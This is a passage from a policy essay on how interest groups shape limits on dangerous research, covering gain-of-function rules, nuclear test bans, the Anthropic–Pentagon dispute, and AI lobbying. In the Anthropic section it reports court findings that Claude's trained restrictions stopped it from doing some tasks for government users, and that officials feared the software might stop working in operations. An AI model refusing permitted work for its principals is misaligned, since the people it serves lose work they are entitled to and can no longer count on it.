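ASM accepted national rules as long as the health department ran them and cities could not impose stricter ones. The scientists also had new evidence. Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the weakened strain of bacteria most laboratories used could not become an epidemic germ. Experiments also suggested that bacteria can take up foreign DNA in nature anyway. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in September, citing the new findings, and Congress passed none of the other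 bills.

The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that policymakers received an account of the Falmouth meeting that overstated the experts' agreement. Some scientists were also acquiring a financial stake in recombinant DNA, since Genentech had opened in 1976 to make drugs with it. Even so, the experts' judgement has held up well. Laboratories have used the technique for half a century without causing any known epidemic, and it gave medicine a plentiful supply of human insulin. NIH loosened its rules from 1979 onwards, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards.

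### The bird flu papers

The two H5N1 papers that became public in 2011 revived the argument. The virus had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made it spread between ferrets. A federal biosecurity board, whose creation The Dispatch traces to the anthrax mailings of 2001, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work.

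In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt, which lasted a year. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed work only a month before the US government issued new rules in February 2013.

The researchers were still able to publish. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier had explained that the altered virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports implied, which was a good reason to reconsider. But Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that result. NIH had funded the research, and its leaders had already defended it in the *Washington Post*.

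### Two statements and a pause

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories admitted to several safety mistakes. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention might have breathed in live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

That July a group of scientists and public health experts, the Cambridge Working Group, asked laboratories to stop creating new potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits and a comparison with safer ways of learning the same things. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, was one of its founders. Scientists for Science, a rival group made up mostly of microbiologists, replied within weeks that research on dangerous pathogens was essential and that laboratories could do it safely. The group added that the benefits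 were often unexpected and so hard to weigh in advance. More than 200 people signed each statement.

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby tried to estimate the risk that year. Past records suggested that a worker caught an infection in about 0.2 percent of secure American laboratories each year. They multiplied this rate by the chance that one infection would spread widely, and estimated that a laboratory working on such a virus had between 1 chance in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic in any year. They put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

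Fouchier answered in 2015 that his laboratory was much safer than the ones in those records, and that an infection there should spread to others less than once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure may well be too high for the best laboratories, but Fouchier's is hard to believe. Even a one-in-a-million chance that their lowest estimate was right would add more risk than Fouchier's whole calculation.

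They also disagreed about how useful the work was. Supporters said that knowing the dangerous mutations would help officials recognise a threatening strain early and prepare vaccines. Critics replied that flu surveillance was too patchy and slow to use the information, and that a virus might become transmissible through different mutations.

In October 2014 the White House paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause stopped 21 projects, but NIH later exempted 10 of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a panel to review the riskiest proposals. The panel saw only the projects that funding agencies sent it. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments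 and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. Researchers and their funders had the most influence over definitions and procedures, as the theory of concentrated interests predicts.

### From the pandemic to an executive order

The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. Some people think the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, where NIH had funded research on bat coronaviruses, while others think it came from wild or farmed animals. Either way, after the pandemic the danger of an escaped virus was "no longer abstract", as Lipsitch put it in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Clearer guidance needed for risky pathogen experiments* (2022).

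Stricter rules nevertheless came slowly. When the biosecurity board recommended wider reviews in January 2023, one expert wanted an independent agency to run them (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said the proposal was so vague that it might cover the kind of research behind the Ebola vaccine (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). The final rules of May 2024 were narrower than many scientists had feared, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*. Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

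On May 5, 2025, the day before those rules were due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace them. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime and ended it in countries of concern such as China. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service reported that it was unclear whether the older rules still applied until new ones were issued.

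NIH stopped considering new grants for such work within two days, and in July it said it had suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Some of the others studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

Almost none of the 40 listed projects involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has long opposed gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had "simply nullified" the order by not reporting the projects they oversaw. If that is true, NIH officials were protecting the researchers they funded. But Ebright inferred this from what was missing from the list, and a vague definition could also have produced such a list.

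The September deadline passed without a new policy. By then, two NIH advisers who were critics of the research had been dismissed. NIH had also chosen Jeffery Taubenberger, who had helped reconstruct the 1918 flu virus, to lead its infectious disease institute. One of the dismissed advisers, Bryce Nickels, said that officials had mostly argued about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds.

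### The policy of July 2026

The new policy appeared on July 28, 2026, almost eleven months late. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an experiment counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it could do serious harm to society, for instance by overwhelming hospitals, and if it also aims at, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of these outcomes:

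- making a biological agent more harmful (which includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules)
- disrupting immunity to it or making a vaccine less effective
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
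- creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent

Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. The new policy covers any agent and sorts research into four groups.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function, which might lead to a listed outcome | Possible, after independent reviewers check that it is not in the prohibited group |
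| Work in countries of concern, or abroad with institutions or people of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky work in countries with inadequate oversight | Possible, after an assessment of the threat and the institution's oversight |

Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal belongs to either of the first two groups. A single government-wide review body then examines the doubtful cases, normally within 90 days. Its members include specialists in biology, law enforcement and national security, and none may have a conflict of interest. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say a project raises no concern. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has written that funding agencies will no longer review their own work. But the separation is less complete than the one Congress made for reactors, because the funding agencies set up the review body, which only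 makes recommendations to them.

Researchers who find that their work may have become prohibited must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions can lose their current federal funding for violations and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

The ban applies to federal money. A university that receives federal money must report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year, but the policy only encourages companies without federal funding to follow similar procedures. Stopping all such research would require a new law. The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. It also does not prohibit purely computational work, including the use of software to design new organisms, unless the work involves an entity of concern. Agencies can ask for a faster review in a public health emergency or when the research is critical to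 national security, if the likely benefits exceed the risks.

Agencies had 120 days, until November 17, to send institutions detailed guidance, though another passage of the policy gives them 180 days, until mid-January. On November 24, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, was still advising institutions to watch for the guidance. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspended projects must wait until both the guidance and the review body are in place. Missed deadlines therefore now keep researchers from restarting their work, whereas in 2025 they postponed the permanent ban.

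### Who supports the policy, and who objects

The US health department (HHS) says that taxpayers should not pay for research that could threaten lives, and that work on vaccines and treatments will continue. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

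ASM (2026) supports oversight but objects that the policy's definitions are broad, its penalties high and its line between "dangerous" and "potential" research ambiguous. The line is ambiguous because the policy bans experiments with a "substantial" risk of a listed outcome and lets those with a "non-trivial" chance go to reviewers, but never defines "substantial". ASM's strategy chief, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

 

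Martonicz (2026) found critics among infection-control specialists too, in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection control at a Californian hospital, said ending the funding undermines the main defence against new diseases. Brenna Doran, a consultant in San Francisco, asked what gap in the existing safeguards another oversight committee would fill. Vangie Dennis, a consultant on surgical care, was more favourable and stressed the value of careful oversight and transparency.

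Gronvall told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that she thought the new policy was meant to chill all research related to infectious disease. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, has wanted tighter rules for more than a decade and had cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. But he criticized the new policy, saying it could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" in practice.

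### Self-interest or informed judgement?

Scientists who resist limits may be protecting their grants, or they may know better than outsiders what the work is worth. Often both are true, since people choose a field partly because they believe in it. Their motives are hard to observe, but their behaviour gives some clues.

One sign of good faith is that objectors propose other limits that would stop some of their own work. Berg and his colleagues asked for a moratorium that applied to their own experiments, so they deserved more trust when many of them later said that the danger was smaller than they had feared. ASM's position in 1977 was weaker evidence of good faith, since it accepted national rules partly to escape stricter local ones. In 2026 ASM offered to help design a clearer process, but its statement did not name any kind of experiment that should stop, so the offer required its members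 to give up very little.

Lipsitch, like ASM, calls the policy unclear, but he has less to lose from it. His work does not depend on creating dangerous viruses, and he has spent years criticising those whose work does. Self-interest is therefore a poor explanation for their agreement. He and ASM still disagree about the experiments at the centre of the dispute, so his criticism of the wording does not support those who want to keep making pathogens more transmissible.

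The tuberculosis projects are a more direct test. If the reviewers clear most of them, the critics will have been right that the government's definition caught work with little pandemic risk. The case for outside review will look much stronger if the reviewers find serious dangers that the researchers had missed. Gronvall also objects that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which no reviewer can settle. That is a fair complaint about a rule that punishes wrong guesses, but it is also a reason for caution, because an experiment can turn out more dangerous than anyone expected.

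People who support restrictions have interests too. Politicians can win votes by attacking unpopular scientists, and researchers in other fields may hope for a larger share of the budget. The same questions apply to them, including whether they would accept a narrower rule if it stopped the most dangerous work.

### Why restriction won in 2026

The pandemic is only part of the explanation. COVID-19 had killed millions of people by the time the government wrote the 2024 rules, but those rules still left funding agencies to decide which projects needed the strictest review.

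The larger change after 2024 was in who ran the agencies. Researchers had exercised much of their influence through NIH, which shared their view of the work's value. In 2025 Bhattacharya took over NIH and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. the health department, and both men blamed this kind of research for the pandemic. Scientists had also lost some authority with the president's party. In Pew surveys, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from more than four in five in April 2020 to about two in three in 2024. The day after the policy's release, a Senate committee questioned Anthony Fauci, who had led NIH's infectious disease institute for decades. *Fauci Hearing Brings Renewed Scrutiny to Risky Gain-of-Function Research* (Zdan, 2026) reported that the hearing had renewed attention to the subject.

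How the government imposed the limits also mattered. In 1977 the scientists only had to stop Congress from passing a bill. In 2025 the president could change the conditions of federal grants without Congress, so the researchers had no bill to block. A utility that owns its reactor can keep running it while challenging a new rule in court, but a virologist who depends on grants has to stop work when the funding ends. The exemption for essential medical products probably also gave drug companies less reason to oppose the limits, and they were the wealthy allies most likely to help the researchers.

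Because the restriction was imposed through grant conditions, another president can undo it in the same way. It is also incomplete, since private laboratories can continue the research and agencies have yet to explain how they will apply the definitions. Officials will need scientists' help to work that out, and scientists have had the most influence over technical decisions of this kind.

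## What happens when the military wants the hazardous technology?

American virologists lost their funding in 2025 because they depended on a government that had turned against their work. Nuclear weapons laboratories also depend on government money, but the armed forces want what they make, and the armed forces are part of the state that would have to impose any limits.

The armed forces, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories often supervise themselves and can keep their mistakes secret, whereas a utility has to satisfy an outside regulator. In December 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine from its Hanford plutonium works in Washington state, in an experiment on detecting similar Soviet plants from the air. The accident at the Three Mile Island power plant released about 15 curies. People downwind of Hanford did not learn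 of the experiment until 1986.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much a country needs a weapon. In the 1960 election John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Secret spy-plane photographs cast doubt on the gap, but President Eisenhower did not want to reveal them. Kennedy had already sped up the American missile programme by September 1961, when American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25.

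Military backers can also argue that restraint would help a rival. A country that gives up a weapon might expose itself to attack, unlike one that closes a reactor.

### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma. When one country arms to feel safer, its rival feels less safe and arms too, and both may end up in more danger than before. In the table, which uses invented numbers, countries A and B can each build a weapon or hold back. The first number is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

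| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries most want neither to build, but A does very badly if it holds back alone. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 4p to A on average, and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better only if p is above two thirds. If each country thinks the other is 60 percent likely to hold back, both build, although neither wants an arms race.

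Verification means checking, with inspectors, satellites or sensors, whether the other side is keeping its promise. It gives A time to respond before B's head start matters. If this raises the value to A of holding back alone from 0 to 1.5, A does better by holding back as long as p is above one third.

Some governments would rather be ahead than have both sides hold back. If building alone were worth 5 to A instead of 3, A would build no matter what it expected B to do. Verification could still deter A if inspectors caught it early, because B would then start building immediately and A would end up with a payoff closer to 2.

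### The laboratories and the test ban

Nuclear tests in the atmosphere scattered radioactive fallout around the world, and by the mid-1950s many people wanted to ban them. In June 1957 Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who had founded the weapons laboratory at Livermore, told Eisenhower that more testing would produce bombs with very little fallout. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, they told reporters about weapons that were 96 percent "pure", and Eisenhower soon predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years. They had used the public's fear of fallout as an argument for more testing. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, remained sceptical and urged Eisenhower not to change his position on a ban.

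At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced it was halting its nuclear tests, which put Washington under great pressure to respond, according to the National Security Archive. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study how to detect secret tests, and a moratorium began in the autumn.

An official paper published by the U.S. State Department described how suspending nuclear tests would hurt weapons development. The United States' heavy warheads were already close to the best possible, but it needed more tests to improve light ones for weapons such as the Polaris submarine missile. The laboratories would also decline, and how quickly would depend partly on whether their staff thought the suspension was permanent. Time's *The Atom* described the moratorium as frustrating for the weapons specialists, who did not know when the country would need them again. In July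 1959 Livermore reported that the moratorium was still the most important influence on its work.

The weapons scientists had the most influence over verification, because they knew better than anyone how a country might cheat. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that exploding a bomb inside a huge underground cavern could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of about 300. This made the negotiations harder, because the Americans now wanted more protection against cheating than the Soviet Union would accept. In 1966 an American experiment in a salt cavern confirmed the effect, but found a reduction by a factor of only about 70.

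The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history the next month. Teller said in an interview for Web of Stories that these tests let the Soviets catch up with American nuclear technology. The tests do show that a rival can use a pause to prepare. But the moratorium was an informal promise without inspections, and Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States felt free to resume testing.

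### What the military received for the 1963 treaty

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, agreed to support it in return for four safeguards. The government had to carry out a vigorous programme of underground tests, keep the laboratories modern and attractive to scientists, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, and improve its ability to detect foreign tests.

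These safeguards were a side payment, meaning money, programmes or other concessions given to a group in return for accepting a restriction. Teller and John Foster, Livermore's director, still argued against the treaty, but Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos supported it, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and the United States carried out roughly two thirds of all its nuclear tests after 1963.

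A complete ban on nuclear testing would have threatened the laboratories much more than a partial one. When President Carter pursued a complete ban in 1978, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore met with him to explain why they needed to keep testing. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos later said they had changed Carter's mind. Carter had other reasons to hesitate, including opposition from the Joint Chiefs and worsening relations with Moscow.

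### Stockpile stewardship and the vote of 1999

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992, after the Cold War had ended and Congress had voted for a moratorium. In 1995 President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. He promised the laboratories a programme called stockpile stewardship, which would use supercomputers, powerful lasers and close inspection of old warheads to check that the weapons still worked.

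The government planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on the programme for ten years. Comparable work during the Cold War had cost less than $4 billion a year on average, adjusted for inflation, so the laboratories were due to receive more for maintaining weapons without tests than they had for designing and testing them. Livermore got the National Ignition Facility, a building with 192 lasers that cost about $3.5 billion, roughly three times the original estimate. Clinton also promised to consider withdrawing from the treaty if the government could no longer certify an important type of warhead without a test.

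Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. On October 7, 1999, the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories told a Senate committee that stewardship, the program for maintaining warheads without test explosions, was going well but would need many more years, and that they could not guarantee it would replace testing. Paul Robinson of Sandia, the most doubtful of the three, warned that the United States would be at an intolerable disadvantage if it gave up even the smallest tests while other countries carried out tests too small to detect.

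Six days later, the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority to pass. Opponents could quote the directors' uncertainty. News reports that the CIA could not reliably detect very small Russian tests also helped them, as did opposition from several former defense secretaries. Party politics mattered too. The Senate had finished Clinton's impeachment trial only that February, and Republican leaders scheduled the vote with about two weeks' notice. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a delay, so some who voted no might have been open to persuasion.

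The side payment did not win enough votes, but it probably softened the laboratories' opposition. Their directors had tried to talk a president out of a test ban in 1978, but in 1999 they offered qualified support for the alternative to testing. They had a financial reason to call the programme promising but unfinished, though this was also true, since the new lasers and computers were years from completion. For the next 25 years the laboratories kept certifying the weapons without nuclear tests. By fiscal 2024, the budget for nuclear weapons work, which now included making new warhead parts, had reached about $19 billion.

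### Testing policy today

As 2026 ends, neither the United States nor Russia has a ratified commitment to stop all nuclear tests. Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. A few days later, President Putin told officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations. As of early 2026, neither country was known to have resumed explosive nuclear testing.

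Each government said it was reacting to others, as the security dilemma predicts. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020. The organisation that monitors the treaty replied that its system had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear weapon test. Its stations had detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which released less energy than 1,000 tons of TNT, but a very small or well-hidden explosion could go undetected. The technical dispute is therefore much the same as in 1959, although the range of tests a country could hide is now smaller.

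### The missile with senators behind it

Contractors also defend weapons programmes, as do communities where the weapons are built or based. Sentinel is a planned American nuclear missile that will sit in 450 silos across five states. In 2024 the Pentagon reviewed the programme and put its cost at nearly $141 billion, 81 percent over the original budget. The review could have ended the programme, but the Pentagon called it essential. William LaPlante, the Pentagon official in charge of buying weapons, said he knew the costs but also the risks of not modernising the nuclear forces.

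In *World-Ending Maneuvers?*, Aboukhater and Hartung blame a lobby for the survival of Sentinel, a land-based nuclear missile program. Senators from Montana, North Dakota, Utah and Wyoming, which have missile bases or major work on Sentinel, formed a coalition to protect the program. The coalition's members received more than $3 million from Sentinel contractors over four election cycles. In the same period, makers of such missiles spent over $226 million on lobbyists. Northrop Grumman, the main contractor, says that developing the missile will create 10,000 jobs, about 2,250 in Utah. In a 2020 poll, 61 percent of Americans supported phasing out land-based nuclear missiles, but few are likely to base their vote on the issue.

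Aboukhater and Hartung campaign against the programme, and their figures do not prove that the money bought support. The contractors also make aircraft, submarines and satellites, so much of their lobbying had other purposes. They gave money to 92 of the 100 senators, so donations do not explain well why four states care so much more about the programme than the rest. Jobs and bases explain it better. When the United States reduced its deployed missiles under a treaty with Russia, the Pentagon kept 50 emptied silos in working order, as senators from the host states wanted. The Pentagon also had a military reason to keep them, since an enemy would have to aim at every silo.

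### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The weapons laboratories resisted limits in the nuclear cases, but in the largest American dispute over military AI so far, the supplier, Anthropic, asked for limits and the military refused. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, agreed to pay the company up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and fire without a human decision.

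That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called the concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

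Anthropic refused the final offer on February 26, 2026. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts.

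In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Days before the designation, Hegseth had suggested using a different law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company afterwards. Lin did not think officials would have done either if they had really feared sabotage. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. In an earlier ruling, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, Lin had written that the department "could just stop using Claude". Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's justification, called that ruling "a disgrace".

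A month after Lin's second ruling, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the operation, which made officials doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company still shapes each new version through training. They accepted that its motives were good, but held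 that the law covers anyone who might interfere with a product's operation, whatever their reasons.

The two rulings conflict less than the results suggest. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the first law, which is narrower, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Their main factual disagreement is about motive. The appeals court thought Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, while Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of it. An army has good reason to avoid software that it fears may stop working in combat, but that does not explain why contractors should have to stop using Claude for unrelated civilian work.

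The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, argued that Congress had written the law against deceptive sabotage, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies, which have their own interest in enforcing contracts. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that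 favoured the executive.

A single supplier can do little to restrain the Pentagon when it can buy from others. The Pentagon would find limits harder to refuse if all the leading developers insisted on them, but each developer can win a contract by accepting terms that another has rejected.

### A security agency that wanted a pause

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency that their AI models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The companies had not broken encryption but thought they might be able to with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results.

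In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had both found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and they announced no pause. But according to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), Reuters reported the next day that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused. Anthropic's work had reportedly been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and VandeHei was not sure that every company had complied.

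The NSA's request fits its interests, because a method for breaking encryption could spread to every rival at once and the United States has a great deal to protect. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking research and give it a first look at important findings. That could help it read foreign messages before anyone fixed the weakness. But the agency has publicly urged organisations to adopt newer encryption without these weaknesses, which would make such findings less useful for spying.

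This pause came much faster than any test ban, and without a vote or a published rule. VandeHei reports that the NSA also examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He welcomes this as proactive, and the agency has technical skills that few regulators can match. But outsiders cannot tell what standard the NSA applies, or whether it would hold back a dangerous model that the armed forces wanted to use.

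### Is China racing or regulating?

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that if the United States slows down, China will not. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In an order he signed that December against state AI laws, President Trump described a race with adversaries for supremacy.

The strength of the argument depends on the rule. If one country stopped training its most capable models, a rival might well catch up. But California's law requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so anyone who claims that such a law would give China the lead needs to explain how.

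China already regulates AI products, in some ways more strictly than the United States. Since August 2023, companies whose public chatbots and similar services could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Much of the testing checks for political content the Communist Party dislikes, so it is a poor test of whether a model could escape control or help build a weapon. The 2023 rules also exempt systems not offered to the public, including those used for internal research or by the military.

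China is also trying to catch up. In 2024 it set up a fund worth about $47 billion for its chip industry. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said that year that the company was aiming for human-level general intelligence and that a shortage of advanced chips held it back more than a lack of money. A national plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through 90 percent of key parts of the economy by 2030, but China could reach that goal without building the most powerful model.

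The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that China does not regulate, but it does not show that China would stop if the United States did. American officials who assume it never would are setting p close to zero in the table above, which makes building look right whatever China intends. The two governments reached one narrow agreement in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A broader agreement would be harder to verify than a test ban, because a data centre's power use reveals its size but not what its owner is training there.

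Rivalry can also be a reason for stricter rules. If China can steal an American model, faster American research helps both countries, and VandeHei notes that the companies still police their own security.

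## How has the frontier AI industry fought over its own regulation?

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan 2026) reports that AI companies say fifty different state laws would slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals. But the companies disagree about what should replace those laws. In 2026, some of their backers spent millions supporting a politician's campaign, while others spent millions opposing it.

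The companies have a lot to protect. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In November the International Energy Agency projected $4 trillion of investment related to data centers by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable.

Political spending is tiny compared with revenue. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, and the $79 million that AI groups spent on the 2026 congressional elections equals about seven hours of the two companies' revenue. If a rule would cost them 1 percent of revenue, or $1 billion a year, spending $79 million to stop it would pay for itself within a year if it cut the rule's chance of passing by eight percentage points.

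### California and New York

The first big fight was over SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm occurred. Legislators made many of these changes, and Anthropic then gave the bill tentative support, as Rogelberg (2026) describes it in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying that it was too broad and could stifle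 innovation. The legislature had passed it comfortably, so its opponents had only Newsom left to persuade. But Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress had also objected, so it is unclear how much the companies' lobbying contributed to the veto.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year later with Anthropic's endorsement. It kept the requirement for a written safety framework but dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the liability for catastrophes. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead.

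New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The governor's changes removed the ban on models that posed an unreasonable risk and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Companies that wanted no state law lost in both states, but those willing to accept one got a law that costs them little. The theory of concentrated interests predicts an outcome much like this for technical details that few voters follow.

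### Washington and Brussels

The companies' larger aim is pre-emption, a federal law that overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed the ban, while OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state rules. Supporters tried again that winter with a defense bill. NOTUS, a political news site, reported that both attempts failed because of bipartisan opposition.

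President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order cannot repeal them. In 2026 Trump and congressional leaders tried again to pass a federal law pre-empting state AI laws, according to *AI Money Watch Tracks Big Tech Super PAC Leading the Future*, a statement by Demand Progress, which opposes pre-emption. Meanwhile, states kept legislating, as Illinois did in July.

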